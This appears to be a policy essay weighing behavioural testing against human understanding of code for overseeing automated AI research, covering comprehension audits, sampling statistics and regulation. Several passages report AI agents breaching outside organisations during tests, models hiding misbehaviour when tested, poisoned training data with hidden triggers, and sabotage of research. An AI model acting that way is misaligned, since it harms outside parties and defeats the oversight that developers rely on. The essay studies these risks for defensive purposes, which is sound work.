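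With millions of runs, software has to detect the cheating, and agents may have written that software. If it counts a crashed run as a pass, the developer will get an excellent score for a bad model, and repeating the test will give the same score. The developer can test the software's behaviour by giving it runs known to be failures and checking whether it catches them. But this covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, whereas an engineer who reads the scoring code can look for others.

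Developers use software to monitor and restrain AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues similarly argue that the people responsible for this software must understand its code if they are to rely on it. This weakens the premise that testing can replace understanding, because people still need to understand the tests and monitors.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides of the argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and a few days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. In both cases the evidence came from the agents' behaviour. Nobody appears to have predicted the breaches from how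 the developers had trained the models.

But the breaches happened in tests, and in each case the developer had misjudged what the agents could reach. Someone who understood the test environment might have seen that it was connected to real organisations. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are the clearer example, because an engineer can check the configuration beforehand without knowing how the model works internally. Regulators also can't treat more testing as free of risk, because testing a capable agent can cause the harm they want to prevent.

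As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the developers had not released some of these models to the public, so tests required only before release would have come too late.

### What knowledge of the code can reveal

It is largely true that knowing the code doesn't tell anyone how a trained model will act. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, so their audits don't require contributors to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour. They say the audits are "an early warning and a safety brake" and don't make automated AI research safe.

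A regulator who wants to know whether a model is honest, or whether it will refuse to help build a weapon, has to examine the model itself, because a pass in a comprehension audit is not evidence of either.

Inspecting the code and data can still reveal hazards that ordinary tests would probably miss. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. If the phrase turns up in one task in a billion, a million randomly chosen tests have only a one-in-1,000 chance of including it. Someone inspecting the training data might find the tampering in an afternoon, if they know that part of the data and have a reason to look. They might also miss it, as programmers in experiments missed even simple planted mistakes. An engineer who knows where the training data came from may also notice that it contains the answers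 to a safety test, which the model's score on that test would not show.

One air traffic control failure came from a fault that was easier to find in the code than by testing. On 14 September 2004, controllers in Palmdale, California, lost voice contact with the aircraft they were directing. The failure disrupted about 800 flights, and aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, according to a press report cited by the National Research Council. A countdown timer had shut the system down when it reached zero. No test shorter than the countdown could have revealed this, but someone who read the code and understood the timer could have predicted when the system would stop.

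The Federal Aviation Administration already knew about the fault. It was distributing a repair and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days in the meantime, but they hadn't done so. The backup failed within a minute of starting. The agency understood the fault and gave the right instruction, but that didn't protect anyone because nobody made sure staff followed it.

People can also learn only so much from checking that code does what its specification says. The National Research Council found that code that departs from its specification causes only a tiny proportion of software failures. Most problems come from mistakes about what the system should do. An engineer could therefore explain an AI developer's scoring code perfectly and never notice that it measures the wrong thing. Bodkin and colleagues ask contributors to justify their design decisions as well as explain the implementation,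 so their audit is more likely to expose this kind of mistake than a quiz on individual functions.

### Does understanding take time away from testing?

Comprehension audits compete with behavioural tests for experts, because the few people qualified to conduct an audit could be designing better tests. But running another 10,000 tests mostly takes computing power, while an audit mostly takes people's time.

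Whether that would be a better use of their time depends on how much testing the developer has already done. At the million tasks a day assumed earlier, going from 100 clean tests to 10,000 lowers the upper bound from 30,000 failures a day to 300. Another 100 tests would hardly change it. A developer that has barely tested its model should do that before worrying about whether its engineers can explain the code well. One that has run millions of clean tests would probably learn more by having an expert spend a week on the scoring software.

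Knowledge of a system can also remain useful after its test results go out of date. When the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it attributed 242 to faulty software. In 192 of them, almost 80%, a change made after the original version was finished had introduced the defect. Each change makes earlier test results less relevant. An engineer who understands the change can work out which tests to repeat and which new ones to add. Without that knowledge, the developer must either repeat every test or guess which ones are needed.

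Audits could also affect work that auditors never examine. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, who found that people checked automated systems more carefully when they felt accountable for the decisions. Nobody has tested whether engineers at an AI developer would respond the same way, and they might just as easily spend the time preparing explanations.

Like tests of models, comprehension audits can examine only a sample. If a regulator audits 20 randomly chosen pieces of work and all 20 pass, up to about one in seven of the rest could still fail, at the same 95% confidence. Auditors can't be any more certain about a developer's understanding than testers can about its models, and they will usually have far fewer results.

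### Which hazards can each kind of evidence reach?

Whether evidence of AI behaviour is enough without human understanding depends on how often a failure happens, whether the model hides it, and whether its cause is visible in something people built.

| Hazard | Evidence of behaviour | Human understanding of the code and process |
|---|---|---|
| A common failure in ordinary use | Strong | Weak, though it may help people fix the cause |
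| A rare failure in ordinary use | Limited by the number of realistic tests; monitoring may find it later | Useful only if the cause is visible in the design, code or data |
| A failure that needs an unusual trigger | Weak unless testers know the trigger | Potentially strong, if someone inspects the right part |
| Faulty scoring or monitoring software | Can detect the faults that testers think to plant | Potentially strong |
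| An agent that escapes from a test | Strong evidence afterwards, but the harm may already have happened | Can prevent it if people understand the test environment |
| Misbehaviour that the model hides during tests | Weak in recognisable tests, better with monitoring in real use | Weak |

A comprehension metric would distract a regulator who used it to judge the hazards in the first row. A regulator can find out whether a chatbot often gives dangerous medical advice by running a modest number of tests, which is faster than questioning its engineers about the training code. The metric makes most sense for triggers, scoring software and test environments, where the hazard is in something that people or their agents built and that a person could in principle understand.

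Hidden misbehaviour is the most worrying case, because neither kind of evidence is good for finding it. Researchers may eventually learn to detect it by examining what happens inside a model. Until then, developers depend heavily on monitoring agents in real use and limiting what those agents can access. Engineers can understand the software that monitors agents and limits their access without understanding the model, so that software would be a sensible place to start measuring comprehension.

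## How could a rule on human understanding be written and enforced?

A regulator could require AI developers to show that someone on their staff understands each safety-critical component, have outsiders check a sample, and hold back the affected work when nobody can explain a component. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published regime for frontier AI that makes such evidence a condition for continuing development. Their comprehension audit is a detailed proposal for such a regime, but no company has tried it.

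### What the rule would require

The rule would have to require developers both to write a plan and to carry it out. In the plan, a developer would list the critical components of its system, name the people responsible for each, and say how it will check that they understand them. If the rule required only planning, a developer could find a gap in understanding and continue without fixing it. A developer required only to carry out whatever plan it had would have a reason to promise very little.

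*Management-Based Regulation* points out that a regulator can enforce such a rule only if it can see the data behind the plan and judge whether the plan fits that data.

The rule also has to be specific enough for inspectors to apply consistently. Massachusetts tells firms to evaluate "appropriate" ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, and two inspectors could easily disagree about what is appropriate. Vague wording also makes it easier for inspectors to excuse companies they have grown too close to. EPA's chemical accident rule is more specific. It lets firms write their own operating instructions, but these must cover eight subjects, including the first start-up, emergency shutdown and the consequences of departing from normal conditions. A much more specific rule than this would take away the flexibility that makes planning rules attractive.

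A rule on understanding could follow EPA's pattern by fixing what people must be able to explain and letting the developer decide how to check. It might read:

> The developer must list the components whose failure could allow an unsafe model to be trained or used, and name the people accountable for each. When a change to a listed component takes effect, at least one of those people must be able to explain, without AI help, what the change does, why it should work, what it depends on and how it could fail. The developer must test this on a random sample of changes, record the results and allow an outside auditor to repeat the test.

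The regulator could publish sample questions as non-binding guidance, which it could revise as AI tools change without amending the rule.

### Approval before or inspection after?

A developer that writes its own list of critical components may leave out the ones that nobody understands. The regulator could prevent this by approving each list before it takes effect. It could instead ask developers to file their lists without requiring approval, or read the lists only when it inspects. There are few frontier developers, so approving the lists looks feasible if the regulator has people who can judge them. US meat inspectors often could not judge the HACCP plans they reviewed. Approving individual changes would be impractical because agents produce them too quickly.

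Coglianese and Crum suggest plan approval as one of the stricter measures for AI tools that have already caused trouble. A regulator with too few staff could therefore let developers simply file their lists at first, and require approval from any developer that fails an audit.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are looking for. Coglianese and Lazer explain that an occasional visit is enough to see whether a plant has installed refrigeration equipment, because the equipment stays in place. Checking whether staff keep surfaces clean may require an almost continuous presence, since some firms clean only when an inspector is watching. Understanding of a fast-changing codebase is more like cleanliness. A team that could explain its software in March may not be able to in May, so an annual visit on a date known in advance would reveal little about the team's understanding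 during the rest of the year.

### Who should ask the questions?

Bodkin and colleagues want outside auditors who work inside the company for months, with access to its code, documents and training materials. A review board would oversee them and hear appeals. If the law required the audits, the regulator might serve as this board.

Government inspectors would be more independent than private auditors, but few governments employ people who could question a frontier developer's engineers about training code. Private auditors may have the expertise, but there are few of them and few companies to hire them, so they would be even more tempted than auditors usually are to be lenient with a client. They may also depend on the developer for continued access to its models.

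Bodkin and colleagues say a strong safeguard would be to require external audits and not let the developer choose its auditor. They would also rotate auditors between teams. The regulator could check the audits by repeating a few with different examiners, as long as it did so before the team had time to study.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both already committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, but the access would make such tests possible.

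### Choosing what to audit

The audit examines a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training dataset or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution might include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

Auditors follow the company's experiments, code changes and upcoming releases. They may choose a contribution because it is important or novel, because it seems to have had little review, or at random. They study it without telling the team, and may then drop it if the risk is low or the records show that people understood the work. If they drop it, they write a short report explaining why. They can't drop contributions they selected at random, because that would bias estimates of how often teams fail.

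The fictional audit of the software that automatically chose the best-scoring model shows how auditors might use warning signs. Bodkin and colleagues write that "every process metric was green" while the team's understanding declined. The usual checks, such as whether a colleague had reviewed each change, missed the problem. The auditors picked the team using a cruder comparison, which showed that the amount of code it merged had tripled while review comments per line had fallen.

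### The meeting

Once the auditors decide to go ahead, the team gets only short notice, so that its members can't fill gaps in their understanding by studying beforehand. The company proposes who should attend. The auditors compare the names with the project's history and can insist on others.

The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. Auditors may use AI to prepare, but they must understand the contribution well enough to ask follow-up questions themselves. Auditors should allow for contributors' anxiety, disability and language difficulties, because the audit doesn't test how well people speak.

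How deep the answers must go depends on the subject. The questions below are invented examples about software that selects training data.

| Subject | Understanding required | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Deep | Why does the software remove duplicates before it scores documents for quality? |
| Implementation | Deep | What happens to a document if the scoring program crashes? |
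| Process | Deep | Why did the team abandon the previous filter? |
| Key findings | Good familiarity | How much did the new filter improve the model, and how did the team measure it? |
| Analysis of results | Good familiarity | Which test results got worse, and what did the team do about them? |
| Causes of model behaviour | No more than the industry generally knows | Why does the model now give shorter answers? |

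At least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions about each important aspect of the system, but different people can cover different aspects. This is realistic for a large team, but the auditors would also need to ask how the parts interact.

### What the grades mean

A team can pass, pass on conditions or fail. It fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of weak understanding in an important area. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas and sets a deadline for closing them. It can also cover knowledge lost when somebody leaves. If the system is important, Bodkin and colleagues think two months is a reasonable time for successors to recover that knowledge.

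Another of their fictional cases shows how little a pass can mean. An engineer tests a model nearly ready for release and sees a six-point swing on one benchmark. He can name three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, and finding out would take about two days. He reruns the test with different settings, gets a normal result and reports that one. He can't justify leaving out the earlier result when the auditor asks him to.

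The team passes because the engineer understands what he did and can discuss it. The auditors treat the error as bad scientific judgment and recommend more rigorous analysis. Bodkin and colleagues make this distinction deliberately, so that a failure means understanding has been lost and the audit doesn't give people a reason to hide mistakes. That is sensible for measuring comprehension, but a regulator who saw the pass might wrongly assume that the benchmark result was sound. The audit report would have to separate its judgment of the team's understanding from its judgment of the science.

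The line is also hard to apply. Under the grading criteria, a team fails if it can't explain how it made a process decision. The engineer could explain how he decided to leave out the result but couldn't defend the decision. Another examiner might reasonably have failed him.

### What happens after a failure

When a contribution fails, its team stops developing it, and the company pauses the release and internal use of any system that depends on it. For the scoring software, the team would have to find out whether a failed run had ever been passed on, correct the code and show the auditors that it now understood how the software worked.

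The penalties increase with repeated failures or failures in critical systems. The responsible unit then loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work stops until it does, so a company gains nothing by delaying it.

The team can appeal to the review board, but the restrictions stay in force while the board decides. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because team members could study before a new one.

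These consequences are meant for the organisation. Bodkin and colleagues want no disciplinary action against the people questioned and no effect on their performance reviews. Otherwise engineers would have the same reason to bluff as Esso's operators did. But even with this policy, a team that holds up a major release will probably feel some pressure from colleagues.

The pause would be difficult to apply to software that every model depends on, such as the program that scores safety tests. A failing grade there could stop all the company's releases, so auditors might hesitate to give one. The rule should also let urgent security fixes through. Withdrawing a release is safe only if the previous version is safer. A regulator could start with a deadline for fixing most gaps in understanding and an immediate pause for a short list of components, which would also give developers less reason to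 avoid looking for gaps.

Under the proposal, the company's engineering and research leaders enforce the pause in work, and the auditors monitor compliance. In a legally binding scheme, the auditors would need to report breaches to the regulator, and the regulator would need the power to impose a penalty larger than what the company could gain by continuing the work.

### What 17 audits can show

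If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the formula used earlier for clean tests also gives the chance that n random audits find at least one failure:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this to estimate how many audits a company needs, and their figures are correct. The last column below is an addition.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance | Chance that 17 audits find none |
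|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 42% |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 17% |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | Under 1% |

Seventeen audits in a quarter would almost certainly expose a company where 25% of the work would fail, but they could easily miss a failure rate of 5%. Even that rate may be far too high if the 5% includes the software that monitors agents. At the proposed rate of two audits a week, a pair of auditors would need 45 weeks to complete 90 audits.

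The table gives the chance of seeing a failure, but a regulator can't use it to work out how common failures are. If one of 17 sampled contributions fails, the true failure rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 29%, at 95% confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors never make mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of the contributions that should fail, the number of audits needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure rises from 17 to 24 at a true failure rate of 25%, and from 90 to 130 at 5%. Auditors who wrongly fail one sound contribution in 20 would report at least one failure in 17 audits 58% of the time, even if every contribution at the company were sound. A single failure therefore justifies a closer look at that contribution, but not a conclusion about the whole company.

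Random audits also provide almost no information about any particular component. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and auditors examine 17 at random, each contribution has a 1.7% chance of being examined. The regulator should therefore have auditors examine the few most dangerous components every time and use random sampling to estimate how well staff understand the rest.

Even perfect audits would measure how often people can't explain their work, and some work they can't explain will have no defects. The sampling table can't show whether passing audits makes a model safer.

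### The cost, and a trial

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial of at least 22 audits at one frontier developer, in which the auditors would have no power to stop work. Two auditors would spend about two weeks of the trial learning how the company operates. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the trial would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of setting up access.

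That comes to about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which is very little for a frontier developer. But the estimate leaves out the time engineers spend studying code they might otherwise have skimmed, and the cost of a pause, which could be far larger than all the rest.

One target for the trial is for two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time. This is easier to meet if nearly every team passes, because two auditors who each passed 95% of teams at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. The trial should therefore report how often the auditors agree on the gaps themselves.

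Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the trial found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit had missed the gaps. Including some teams with known gaps would help. The company could ask a few engineers to be audited on a component they had just inherited, without telling the auditors who they were. If those engineers also passed, the company would know that the audit didn't work.

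### A paired indicator for one component

A regulator wouldn't have to wait for full audits. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. A developer can measure understanding with short tests and control by counting the defects that get through. The tests are a leading indicator and the defect count is a lagging one, a pairing that HSE recommends for chemical plants.

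The software that selects training data is a suitable component because a mistake in it can affect a whole model. The leading indicator would be the share of sampled changes that their owners can explain. Each week, an examiner from another team would pick ten recent changes at random and ask each change's owner what the change does, why it should work and how it could fail. The owners would get no warning and no help from AI.

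After four weeks the examiner would have 40 results. Suppose owners can normally explain 90% of changes. If the company had to act whenever the sample fell below 90%, chance alone would set off the alarm in 37% of these four-week periods. If it acted when owners could explain fewer than 32 of the 40, false alarms would fall to under 2%, and the sample would still detect a drop to 70% about nine times in ten. As with HSE's tolerances, the team that owns the software shouldn't set this limit itself. (These numbers are illustrative.)

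The lagging indicator would be the share of sampled changes that turn out to have defects, and how long people take to find them. Chan and colleagues propose a defect record that would include both measures, along with each defect's severity and whether staff found it during review, after review or once the work was in use. For training data, it matters most whether staff found the defect before or after the company trained a model on the data.

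The average time taken to find defects can mislead because it can rise when a company searches more thoroughly. If staff find three defects after 5, 10 and 15 days, the average is 10 days. If a more thorough search then finds one that had been there for 200 days, the average rises to 57.5 days. One remedy is to compare changes of the same age, for example by counting only the defects found within 90 days of each change, and to list defects found later separately.

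The two indicators can agree or disagree, and each combination calls for a different response.

| | Few defects, found early | Many defects, or defects found late |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners can explain most changes** | Consistent with good control, so keep checking | Understanding isn't preventing these defects, so find out what kind they are |
| **Owners can't explain many changes** | Other safeguards may be working, or nobody has found the defects yet | Pause non-urgent changes and restore understanding |

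If both results are good, the developer has some evidence that its control works, but it would also get these results if the questions were easy and nobody was looking for defects. To check, the developer could plant a few harmless faults and see who catches them. Chan and colleagues propose a related test in which an AI system tries to sabotage research and the company measures how often its safeguards detect the attempts.

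If owners explain their changes well but defects keep appearing, the questions may cover the wrong things. Two changes might each make sense alone but interact badly, or the specification might be wrong. The examiner should check whether better explanations would have exposed the defects. If not, the company would do better to improve its tests than to spend more time on explanations.

When explanations of a system are poor but few defects have been found, the company may be measuring the wrong thing or may just have been lucky. The same doubt arises when inspections are late but nothing has failed. Planting faults can help settle the question. If the safeguards catch nearly all of them, a regulator could reasonably relax the requirement there and use the examiners elsewhere. If many get through, the low defect count probably means that nobody has found the real defects.

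If a company finds both poor explanations and defects, it should act before it knows the exact cause. A rushed deadline could have caused both, so requiring engineers to study the code may not be enough.

Over time, these records would also allow the comparison suggested earlier between work that people understood and work that they didn't. Ten changes a week make 520 a year. If owners could explain 468 of them, of which 19 had defects, and couldn't explain the other 52, of which 7 had defects, the defect rates would be about 4% and 13%. That difference would be a reason to take the indicator seriously, though harder changes may be both more difficult to explain and more likely to go wrong. The company should study or withdraw the changes that nobody could explain, but doing so would also prevent some of the defects that would have shown the link.

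Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of collecting defect data as low to moderate and say it requires the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a defect and track which parts AI wrote. Existing checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes, which would make AI-written code look safer than it is. A company may not want outsiders to see the results, so a regulator would probably have to accept them in confidence.

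### What current laws and standards require

Most current rules for frontier AI concern how a company manages risk. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, assign responsibility for managing risks and report serious incidents. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, including for models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026.

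Bodkin and colleagues cite the EU code and the New York and Illinois laws as reasons developers are adopting more formal processes. Their statement that no regime requires evidence of understanding is fairly narrow, because it covers only requirements a company must meet to continue its work. A rule could ask for training or competent staff without requiring a company to show evidence of understanding before it continues.

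California's approach might still make a voluntary promise binding, because the law would require a developer to carry out any comprehension audits it included in its published framework. That requirement also gives a cautious developer a reason to leave the audits out.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a comprehension requirement. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. But this duty concerns oversight of a finished system and doesn't require engineers to understand the code when they approve it. Bodkin and colleagues also find the required level of understanding poorly specified.

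Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both have certificates that cover model development. Bodkin and colleagues say the audit checks whether management processes exist and doesn't address what staff understand. Like other ISO management standards, ISO 42001 requires competent staff, but a company can judge competence by education, training or experience. HACCP similarly relies on a completed course. A company could add comprehension audits to its ISO system and treat a failed audit like any other departure from the standard.

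US banking regulators have long expected banks to document and check the models they use for financial decisions. The 2026 revision of their guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more recent. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers:

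- The company monitors its models during training and use, and stops them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
- An independent outsider assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The agreement's signatories can choose their own auditors and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing.

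None of the accord's four layers mentions what staff understand. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) requires an external assessor to judge whether controls are "operating as intended". The assessor could do this by attacking the monitoring software and counting the attacks it catches, without asking anyone to explain the code. But the accord already provides for the assessor and for a board committee to receive the results, so signatories could add comprehension audits without creating new institutions.

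The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October the president also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027.
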